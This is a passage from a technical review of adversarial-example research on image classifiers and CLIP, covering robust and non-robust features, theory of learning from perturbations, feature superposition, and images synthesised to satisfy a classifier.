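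They built robust-only and non-robust-only images in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues, changing a random image until a supervised network represented it like another image. They trained each kind of network on these images, fitted a simple linear classifier to its representations using the assigned labels, and tested it on normal images. The "relative usefulness" of the features is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images. They reported the lowest value across the four methods for each set of images.

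On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Supervised learning did much better with the non-robust images, reaching 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compare them to a backdoor, a mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a class. The network can then classify images by the mark, even though it carries no information about the object. They propose calling a feature truly useful only if many training methods can learn from it.

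The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because a backdoor mark predicts the label only in data that someone has tampered with, and the relabelling experiment showed that non-robust features predict labels on untouched photographs. The features are still useful under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. They were somewhat useful even to the other methods. Their relative usefulness for contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 was 0.433. In another of the paper's experiments, a contrastive network scored 78.5% on normal images, and 0.433 of that is about 34%, more than three times the rate of guessing.

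A second objection is that the other methods may not represent faint signals. Each non-robust image was within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the random image it started from, while the robust images had no such limit. If the pixels of an image vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.5 accounts for about 0.13% of the image's total squared variation. Representing it would do almost nothing to reduce the error of a network trained to fill in missing patches. The linear classifier would then have only the visible object to use, which is unrelated to the label in these images.

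An appendix to the paper helps test this objection. Li and colleagues attacked the three label-free networks, each through its own training objective, and used the perturbations to build new training sets from random noise. They trained all four kinds of network on each set. The table gives their accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images.

| Network that supplied the perturbations | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
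|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Contrastive learning reached 60.0% from its own faint perturbations, so it does not ignore faint signals in general. Supervised learning certainly does not either, yet it reached only 18.7% from the contrastive perturbations. This supports Li and colleagues' view better than their headline figures do, because both methods can learn from small perturbations but mostly learn from different ones. The objection is stronger for masked-image and diffusion models, which learned little even from their own perturbations. Their low scores on the supervised perturbations are therefore weak evidence that those features are useless.

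Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. Some of the gap came from the choice of attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective left a contrastive classifier with 70.3% accuracy, while a simpler attack, which only pushed an image's representation away from its starting point, left it with 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the difference between training methods is not absolute.

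Two networks trained on the same photographs can therefore rely on different fragile patterns, depending on what each is trained to do. The same should hold for learned judges, so averaging a supervised model with a contrastive one should cancel more errors than averaging two supervised models, even if all learned from the same data.

Networks trained on the robust-only images also did poorly under attack. When Li and colleagues tested them with a stronger set of attacks at 4/255, the supervised network classified 3.5% of images correctly and the contrastive one 0.2%. In a separate test with L2 attacks, adding random flips and crops during supervised training on the same robust-only images raised accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 19.5%. Crawford and colleagues later found much the same weakness.

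### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Until 2024, the relabelling experiment had no mathematical explanation. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied one for a network with a single hidden layer and two classes, y = +1 and −1. They assume that the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network classifies a point z by the sign of

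f(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where the sum runs over the training images xₙ, the weights λₙ are positive, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how well xₙ matches z. In effect, each training image votes for its own label, and close matches count for more.

The gradient of f is Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, a composite picture made by adding all the training images of one class and subtracting all those of the other. An attack on any image adds or subtracts a faint copy of this composite, which may look like noise to a person but contains a trace of the whole training set.

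Kumano and colleagues then work out what a second network learns from the attacked images and their new labels y′ₙ. If the attacks have length ε, it classifies z by the sign of

( Σ λ′ₙ y′ₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ ) / ( Σ λ′ₙ ) + ε · f(z) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

The part before the plus sign comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The rest is a scaled copy of the first network's rule. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first part mostly cancel. For a test image that weakly resembles many of the N training images, the first part is at most of order d/N and the copy is of order d/√N, so with enough images the copy is larger. The main exception is a test image that closely matches a few training images.

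Wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule are a harder case, because the images' contributions no longer cancel. With two classes, every label is reversed. If all the weights are equal and every image has length R, the first part becomes −Σ yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩/N, which always works against the copy. The copy outweighs it only if the perturbation length ε is greater than R/√N. With 100 images of length 10, the perturbations must be longer than 1. The theorem allows perturbations only up to about this order of size, so it cannot guarantee success. Kumano and colleagues treat reversed labels separately, by also assuming that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features.

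Their experiments on CIFAR-10 using L2 attacks gave 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with fixed ones. Attacks that changed only a few pixels also worked, giving 54.9% with random labels and 16.8% with fixed ones. This is striking because a few altered pixels do not look much like a natural texture.

These figures may overstate how well the theory applies to real images. A space of 3,072 dimensions can contain at most 3,072 mutually perpendicular images, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theory also predicts that learning should be easier when the perturbations are added to pure noise instead of photographs, because noise contains no misleading objects. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell to about 10% with noise, which is chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for what the network learns to transfer. On MNIST, accuracy from noise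 was about 30%.

In one experiment, the original "images" were random noise with random labels, so there were no classes to discover. A second network, trained only on perturbed noise, still reproduced 99% of those labels when the inputs had 10,000 dimensions. The theory explains how one network's rule passes to another through perturbations, whether or not the rule is any good. This fits Wallace's view that the relabelling experiment is a kind of distillation. The features account is supported not by the copying itself but by a separate fact about what the first network had learned, namely that the copied rule also works on new photographs.

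A second paper by the same researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the condition that the images be perpendicular and allows any data, but it requires a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that square is 9.4 million, before other factors are included, although about 100 hidden neurons were enough in experiments with Gaussian data. The perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images that are more similar to the one under attack.

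The two networks in this theorem start from independent random weights, so a shared starting point cannot explain their agreement. The theorem guarantees that they agree on an input if two simplified formulas, one for each network, have the same sign for that input and are both far enough from zero. Larger perturbations and more inputs make the second condition easier to meet.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

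Evidence that faint adversarial perturbations slightly sway people would favour the features account, because an accident in one network's weights should not affect human vision.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes early evidence of this. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbed images that could fool people who saw them only briefly. People often mistook the cat in one image for a dog. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense and asked which label a computer had probably given them. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label well above chance. Because they were asked to guess the computer's answer, the result shows that the images contain visible hints of the class, not that people mistake them for the real thing.

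Attacks on adversarially trained networks have stronger effects on people. As Davis recounts in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist L2 perturbations, then attacked them with perturbations of length up to 30. People who saw the perturbed images for up to 0.8 seconds changed their judgements of what the pictures showed. Random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on their judgements.

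These perturbations are small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, which is about 130, but they are not faint. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 30 changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. The experiment shows that a network trained to resist small perturbations responds to many of the same changes as people do, but such a network has also learned to ignore most of the patterns in dispute. The brief-viewing experiments are more direct evidence on whether people can use the fragile patterns that an ordinary network relies on.

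### Artefacts that still predict

Buckner argues that researchers wrongly assumed that a pattern must be either signal or noise. Signal processing has a third category, the artefact, a by-product of how an instrument handles its input. A lens flare, for example, reliably indicates a bright light and its rough position, but the flare's shape depends on the lens as much as on the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is another example. When engineers approximate a signal with sudden jumps by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside each jump. The overshoot marks the jump's position accurately but gives the wrong height.

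Non-robust features might be artefacts that are useful for prediction but partly produced by the way deep networks process images. This idea fits adversarial optimization well. A program that finds bright lights by looking for lens flares will do well on ordinary photos, but anyone can raise the score it gives a photo by painting in a flare, which adds no light to the scene.

Buckner suggests separating artefacts from real features by triangulation, a method from sociology. Researchers study the same question with several very different methods, and trust an answer more if the methods agree on it. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test three years later, and by that standard many of the non-robust features of supervised networks look like artefacts of supervised training. Buckner also proposes asking whether changing a feature changes the thing it indicates. Altering the fine texture of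 a photograph, for example, does not change the animal that was photographed.

He does not dismiss a pattern only because people cannot see it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in each other's plumage that people miss. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. A film director may want lens flares, and a scientist predicting how a protein folds may reasonably use a pattern that nobody can interpret.

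One could also treat the matter as settled in favour of features, mainly because the relabelling experiment succeeded, which is very hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are meaningless. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that carry no useful features, but he had to add a special term to the attack to get them. Such examples might matter little in practice if ordinary attacks do not produce them.

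That last step has not held up well. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, ordinary small-budget attacks often exploited errors that other networks did not share, even without a special term in the attack.

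## 2022 to 2026: interference between features inside the network

The features account and the off-manifold account both describe the altered input. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard suggested a cause inside the network. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, and the properties then interfere with one another. An attacker can make many small changes to the input so that the interference adds up and the network detects a property that is not there.

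The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a trained network do. In this field, a feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's snout, whether or not it helps predict a label.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and reconstruct the list. In one case, five features had to pass through a two-dimensional layer. The network gave each feature it kept a direction in the plane and added the directions of the features that were present. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.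 Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

Superposition causes interference between features. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. Because the directions in a pentagon are not perpendicular, a feature with a value of 1 also produces readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features, although all four are absent. The network's last step can remove these false readings by subtracting a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.31 is enough, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69.

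This fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, because their false readings add up to 0.62. Superposition is still useful because the features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 10% of inputs, both neighbours are present only 1% of the time.

### How small overlaps add up

An attacker can create combinations that almost never occur by chance. Suppose feature i has the value aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The reading for a target feature t is

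aₜ + Σ aᵢ (vₜ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and vₜ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. If the attacker changes each of the other features by δᵢ, the reading changes by Σ δᵢ (vₜ · vᵢ). As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels, many tiny terms add up if the attacker gives each δᵢ the same sign as its overlap. For a perturbation of L2 length η, the best choice makes each δᵢ proportional to its overlap, which raises the reading by

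η · √( Σ (vₜ · vᵢ)² )

If a network represents 100 features as directions in 20 dimensions, a typical overlap between two directions is about 0.2, even when they are spread as evenly as possible. For simplicity, let every overlap with the target feature be +0.2 or −0.2, and suppose natural inputs contain two features, each with a value of 1. These two features produce a false reading of at most 0.4 for the target, which the network removes by subtracting 0.5. A target feature that is present then reads 0.5.

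Now an attacker shifts each of the 99 other features by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the false reading. That reading becomes 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, or 0.49 after the subtraction, which is almost the same as the reading for a feature that is really there. If the signs of the shifts were random, the typical false reading would be only 0.1, and the network would remove it.

The whole perturbation has a length of about 0.5. A perturbation of the same length along the target feature itself would raise that feature's reading by 0.5, so perturbing the other features is twice as effective. In general, with n features spread evenly over d dimensions, it is √(n/d − 1) times as effective, which would be ten times with 101 features per dimension.

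Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

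### Changing the overlap in small models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and a layer of 20 numbers, to test whether superposition and robustness each affect the other.

For the first test, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were easier to attack. The one exception, which they could not explain, was that vulnerability dropped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. The data also differed from model to model, which could have affected the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argued that rarer features should, if anything, make a model harder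 to attack, because more of its outputs are switched off.

For the other test, they kept the data the same and trained models on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Many of the robust models were harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

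Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as an indirect measure in ResNet18 image classifiers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a long learned list. The reconstruction should be less accurate when the layer represents more features. Among ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at different strengths, the more robust ones had lower reconstruction error when the autoencoder used the same number of directions.

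Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower the error. But a robust network's activations may also vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to copy however much the features overlap. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point to untested confounds in this measure.

Attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones did. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect the increase under PGD if attacks work by activating many features slightly, but an autoencoder trained on normal images may also need extra features to describe any unfamiliar input.

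### Predicting the attack and its transfer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the correct answer can be calculated after any attack. Each input holds several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network must pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

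Let E be the matrix that maps an input to the narrow layer, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions along which the network reads the source and target classes. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by (wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ. For a given length, this is largest when δ points along

Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

In this task, an attack that follows the formula changes the inputs for a third class in proportion to that class's overlap with wₜ − wₛ. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 may therefore also change the evidence for class 4.

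PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about 0. A close match is to be expected even without superposition, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network points roughly along Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ) either way.

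Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the amount of superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes in perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

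The same setup offers an explanation of transfer between networks, which the earlier geometric accounts lacked. Two networks might both place classes 1 and 2 on perpendicular axes, while one places class 3 halfway between them and the other places it halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2. An attacker trying to turn class 1 into class 2 gains nothing in the first network by changing the evidence for class 3, but in the second, lowering that evidence is the most effective single change. An attack designed for one network therefore wastes much of its perturbation budget on the other.

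Stevinson and colleagues found that patterns in the data determine how similarly different networks arrange their features. Networks tend to place features that often occur together where they interfere less. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cycle linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement up to a rotation, which leaves every overlap the same, and 98% of attacks transferred.

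The data can lead separate networks to make the same accidental errors, so adversarial examples can transfer even when they do not work mainly through patterns that predict the target class. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for the features account, and averaging several models will not always cancel errors caused by interference.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and added a narrow layer just before the classes are read out. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this change with the class's overlap with wₜ − wₛ, excluding the source and target classes. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255.

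| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is high when the layer is narrow, but this follows partly from the design. When the layer has two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack cannot move one score without moving most of the others.

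The last column shows that giving every class its own dimension barely helped here, although it stopped the attacks in the synthetic task. The attack changed the answer on about 80% of correctly classified images with two dimensions and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that the vulnerability is not just a side effect of a weaker network, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose and fell with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures also show that these networks can be vulnerable even when the class directions don't overlap. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment did not measure it.

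They also trained networks without a narrow layer, using different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the last layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training can therefore produce the same structure, although a high correlation does not make a network easier to fool.

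They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis had found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but did not explain why. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposed that the training makes a model drop its non-robust features, which predict well but which a small perturbation can flip, so the model has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

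To test this, Elimadi made a dataset of 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6.0 to represent robust features and 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, an ordinary model kept all 100.

The design made this result very likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 to 1.4, so the attack could overwhelm any weak feature, since these never exceed 0.2. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little to the model's error, because the squared error on a strong feature can be 900 times as large. The task was to reconstruct the input, so there were no labels for the weak features to predict, and Elimadi calls the match to Ilyas and colleagues' definition an approximation. The test shows that adversarial training discards weak features,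 but not that the features it discards in an image classifier are the ones the relabelling experiment detected.

Other evidence contradicts the general claim that robust networks represent fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer uses, giving less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. Adversarial training increased this number up to twofold for simple two-class tasks, but could reduce it by as much as 60% for ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. Wider networks gained more features.

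Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping features if it doesn't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 may have had little spare capacity because it had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But the two teams used different indirect measures, and Bereska and colleagues warn that theirs is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

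### What remains of the older accounts

Superposition combines parts of both accounts. In the example with 100 features, the attacker changes only real features, which the network represents because they are useful. But a natural input contains about two features, while the attack changes 99. Stevinson and colleagues also expect such attacks to leave the data manifold, because natural data do not activate features in these combinations. Training does not correct the errors because they almost never occur in the data.

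The off-manifold account is therefore right about where these inputs lie, but the network's output there depends on how the features overlap. The training data can largely determine this overlap, so the output is not arbitrary. The features account is right that attacks use patterns the network learned for good reason, but most of the altered patterns need not be informative about the target class.

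Superposition is also consistent with the mixture of errors found in the 2019 Distill exchange. If the attacker in the example can also change the target feature, the best attack gets about a fifth of its effect from that feature and the rest from interference. A new network trained on the attacked inputs could learn from the part that comes from the target feature. Nakkiran's non-transferable attack would have had to avoid the target feature and rely on interference that other networks did not share.

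This reading is plausible but untested. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment similarly, suggesting that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not repeat the experiment in a network whose features they knew.

### Evidence from larger models

Large models almost certainly use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 word pieces but predicts them from a layer of 4,096 dimensions. This does not establish whether attacks on such models mainly exploit the overlap between features.

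One of their own results suggests caution, because the shared arrangement that explained transfer in the smaller networks disappeared, at least in the last layer, when they started from a vision transformer already trained on about 15 million images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly from one training run to the next.

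In language models, the evidence is indirect. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with or without attacks on its internal word representations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active on a task of identifying which person a sentence refers to. But the robust models' activations also varied along fewer directions, which could explain the lower error without any change in how much features overlap.

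Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested interference more directly in *Signal in the Noise*, using GPT-2 Small and a smaller model, Pythia-70M. They found pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Pushing a model's activations along one feature's direction made words related to the other feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. Interventions based on pairs that the two models shared also shifted the outputs of Llama-3.1-70B.

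These interventions changed the activations directly or added text to the prompt, so they were not small changes to an input. In the small models, the most effective method pushed along gradients computed from related words, and its effect depended little on the amount of overlap. The experiments show that unrelated features can influence one another in language models, but not that adversarial search succeeds by exploiting this.

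No experiment has yet reduced superposition in a large trained network, while changing as little else as possible, and measured whether the network becomes harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this even in ResNet18. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how common the mechanism is in deep networks. None of these experiments tested attacks on a reward model or an AI grader.

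## 2014 to 2026: images made from scratch to satisfy a classifier or CLIP

An attack with a small budget starts from a real photograph and stays close to it, so a photo of a dog still looks like a dog even when it fools the network. An unrestricted search starts from noise or a blank image and may change every pixel by any amount, so it can end at any image the model gives a high score, whether or not that image resembles a real one.

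The definition of a non-robust feature is less useful here, because an unlimited perturbation can flip any feature. Drawing a good cat is also a legitimate way to raise the "cat" score, so the search goes wrong only when it produces an image that a person would not accept as a cat.

In World A of the two-number example, a typical point with label +1 scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. A gradient search from (0, 0) reaches that score at about (0.003, 0.125). There, x₂ has a typical value for the class, but x₁ has hardly moved, because x₂ contributes 1,600 times as much to the score during the search. If x₁ stands for what people can see, the result still looks blank. In World B, a typical point scores 1, and the search reaches that score by changing x₂ to 0.025, a value that never occurs in the data. Someone looking only at the results would see a blank image with a high score in both worlds.

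### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that people could not recognize but that networks classified with over 99% confidence. They attacked AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, trained on MNIST digits.

Most of the searches used evolution instead of gradients. A program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. It repeatedly made random changes to one of these images and kept the new version for any class in which it beat the current best. In one set of runs, the program changed individual pixels. In another, it evolved small networks that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

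On digits, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, changing individual pixels reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence passed 99% for 45 classes. The pattern-based search reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports a similar median, 86.7%, for AlexNet on real photographs that it classified correctly.

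Many of the patterns contained features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A person told the class could often see why the network had chosen it. Many images repeated one element many times, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. A network that detects parts of an object but is largely insensitive to how they fit together would behave this way. These features are large and visible, and they do predict the class, but no photograph contains them in such arrangements.

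Nguyen and colleagues explained the failure by noting that a classifier estimates the probability of each class given an image, p(y|x), but not how likely the image itself is, p(x). The region it assigns to a class can therefore be much larger than the region that class's training examples occupy, and its confidence can be high far from any of them. This is the off-manifold account, and the paper's pictures also support the features account.

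The transfer results are mixed too. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Random agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%. The search was harder when it had to satisfy the average of three networks with different architectures, but it still reached 90% confidence for 231 classes in 4,000 generations, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

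Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a "fooling images" class and retraining the network. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this did not help. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, made with the same kind of pattern generator, into a class for generated images. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which might not help against images generated in another way.

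Gradient ascent from the average ImageNet image also reached 99.99% confidence, again with mostly unrecognizable results. Shrinking the pixel values and blurring the image after each step made objects easier to see, but with the heaviest blurring, confidence for many classes never reached 99%. How the search changed the image at each step evidently affected whether the result was recognizable.

### Pictures from a robust classifier

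Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues changed the classifier instead of the search in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They ran ordinary PGD towards a chosen class on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each search started from a blurry random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the class. On ImageNet, the search could move an L2 distance of up to 40 in 60 steps.

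The results looked like dogs, birds and other objects, even though the classifier was right on only 45% of ImageNet test images. The features account explains this well, because if adversarial training has removed the fragile patterns, the search can raise the score only by making changes that people can see. The search went more than 13 times as far as the perturbations covered in training, which had length up to 3, and still made sensible changes. We would have no reason to expect that if adversarial training only corrected the network's output close to the training images.

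The pictures also fooled the separate classifier used to compute the Inception Score, which rises when that classifier's predictions are confident and varied. On ImageNet, the pictures scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

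Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their samples are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the classifier used to compute the Inception Score. A score can therefore be misleading even when the images are recognizable.

Robust features can also come from the background instead of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, with an L∞ limit on perturbations, and used it to turn zebras into horses. The changes were implausible because the classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, which is visible, predicts the label, and is hard to change with a small perturbation.

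### Drawing with CLIP

CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder f turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Its text encoder g turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training brings matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The score for image x and text t is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

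score = f(x) · g(t) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖ )

Many images must share each embedding, because an image has 150,528 pixel values and its embedding has only 512 numbers. A typical image can be changed slightly in at least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 independent directions with almost no effect on its embedding. Matching a caption therefore determines very little about the image, and the search method determines the rest.

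Plain gradient ascent on the pixels usually produces noise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes optimizing a noisy grey image to match a text. This produced mainly noise with ordinary CLIP models, but clearly recognizable features of what the text described with adversarially trained ones, much as with image classifiers.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognizable pictures out of ordinary CLIP models. They wrote the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions,

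x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) )

where Pᵣ is a layer of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" stretches each layer to full size. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at once.

The search can still reach every image that the ordinary search could, because the 224 by 224 layer alone can produce them all. But the added layers change how fast different patterns grow. Each colour value in the 1 by 1 layer affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of small contributions from every pixel. These contributions add up if brightening the whole picture would raise the score, but mostly cancel if the pixel gradients look like noise. Broad patterns therefore grow much faster than they would in a pixel-by-pixel search.

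Suppose that in World A, x₁ is a coarse pattern and moves 10,000 times as far as x₂ for the same gradient. The search now reaches a score of 5 at about (4.3, 0.017), and 86% of the score comes from x₁. The model and the set of possible inputs are the same as before, but the result is now visible and exaggerated, since real members of the class have x₁ near 1.

Fort and Whitaker also shifted the picture at random by up to 56 pixels and added pixel noise. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradients over 32 such copies and three CLIP models. Their ablation shows what happened when they left parts of this out:

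| Search method | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct changes to the pixels | Noise-like adversarial pattern |
| Shifts, noise and several CLIP models, but no layers | Some structure, but no coherent picture |
| All of these plus the layers | Recognizable picture |

The methods in the table do not all optimize the same objective. Shifts and noise favor patterns that survive small changes over fragile ones. Adding the layers leaves the objective unchanged, so the last two rows are the cleaner comparison. Fort and Whitaker describe the shifts and noise as crucial too, so the layers alone are not enough. Using three CLIP models helped only slightly.

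The layers favour broad patterns but contain no information about volcanoes or Cambridge colleges, so CLIP must have supplied the content. A search based on CLIP's score can find features people recognize, though a plain search does not reach them first.

The ablation does not show that the noise is meaningless, or that CLIP scores pictures higher than noise. Fort and Whitaker, citing Ilyas and colleagues, describe both the noise and the pictures as "genuinely predictive" of the embedding. But any image with the right embedding is predictive in that sense, while Ilyas and colleagues showed that their patterns predict the labels of real photographs. Repeating the relabelling experiment with the noise images and their captions would be a fairer test.

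Some of the realism comes from the method. The power in the finished pictures falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as in natural images, but adding coarse and fine layers together already tends to produce this pattern. Fort and Whitaker also added phrases with positive or negative weights. They gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because the search otherwise tended to write the caption in the picture. The written word "volcano" is easy to see and is good evidence that the caption mentions a volcano, but it doesn't depict one.

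The quality of the method's images varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker do not have a full theory of why the layers steer the search away from noise.

### Whether another model recognizes the pictures

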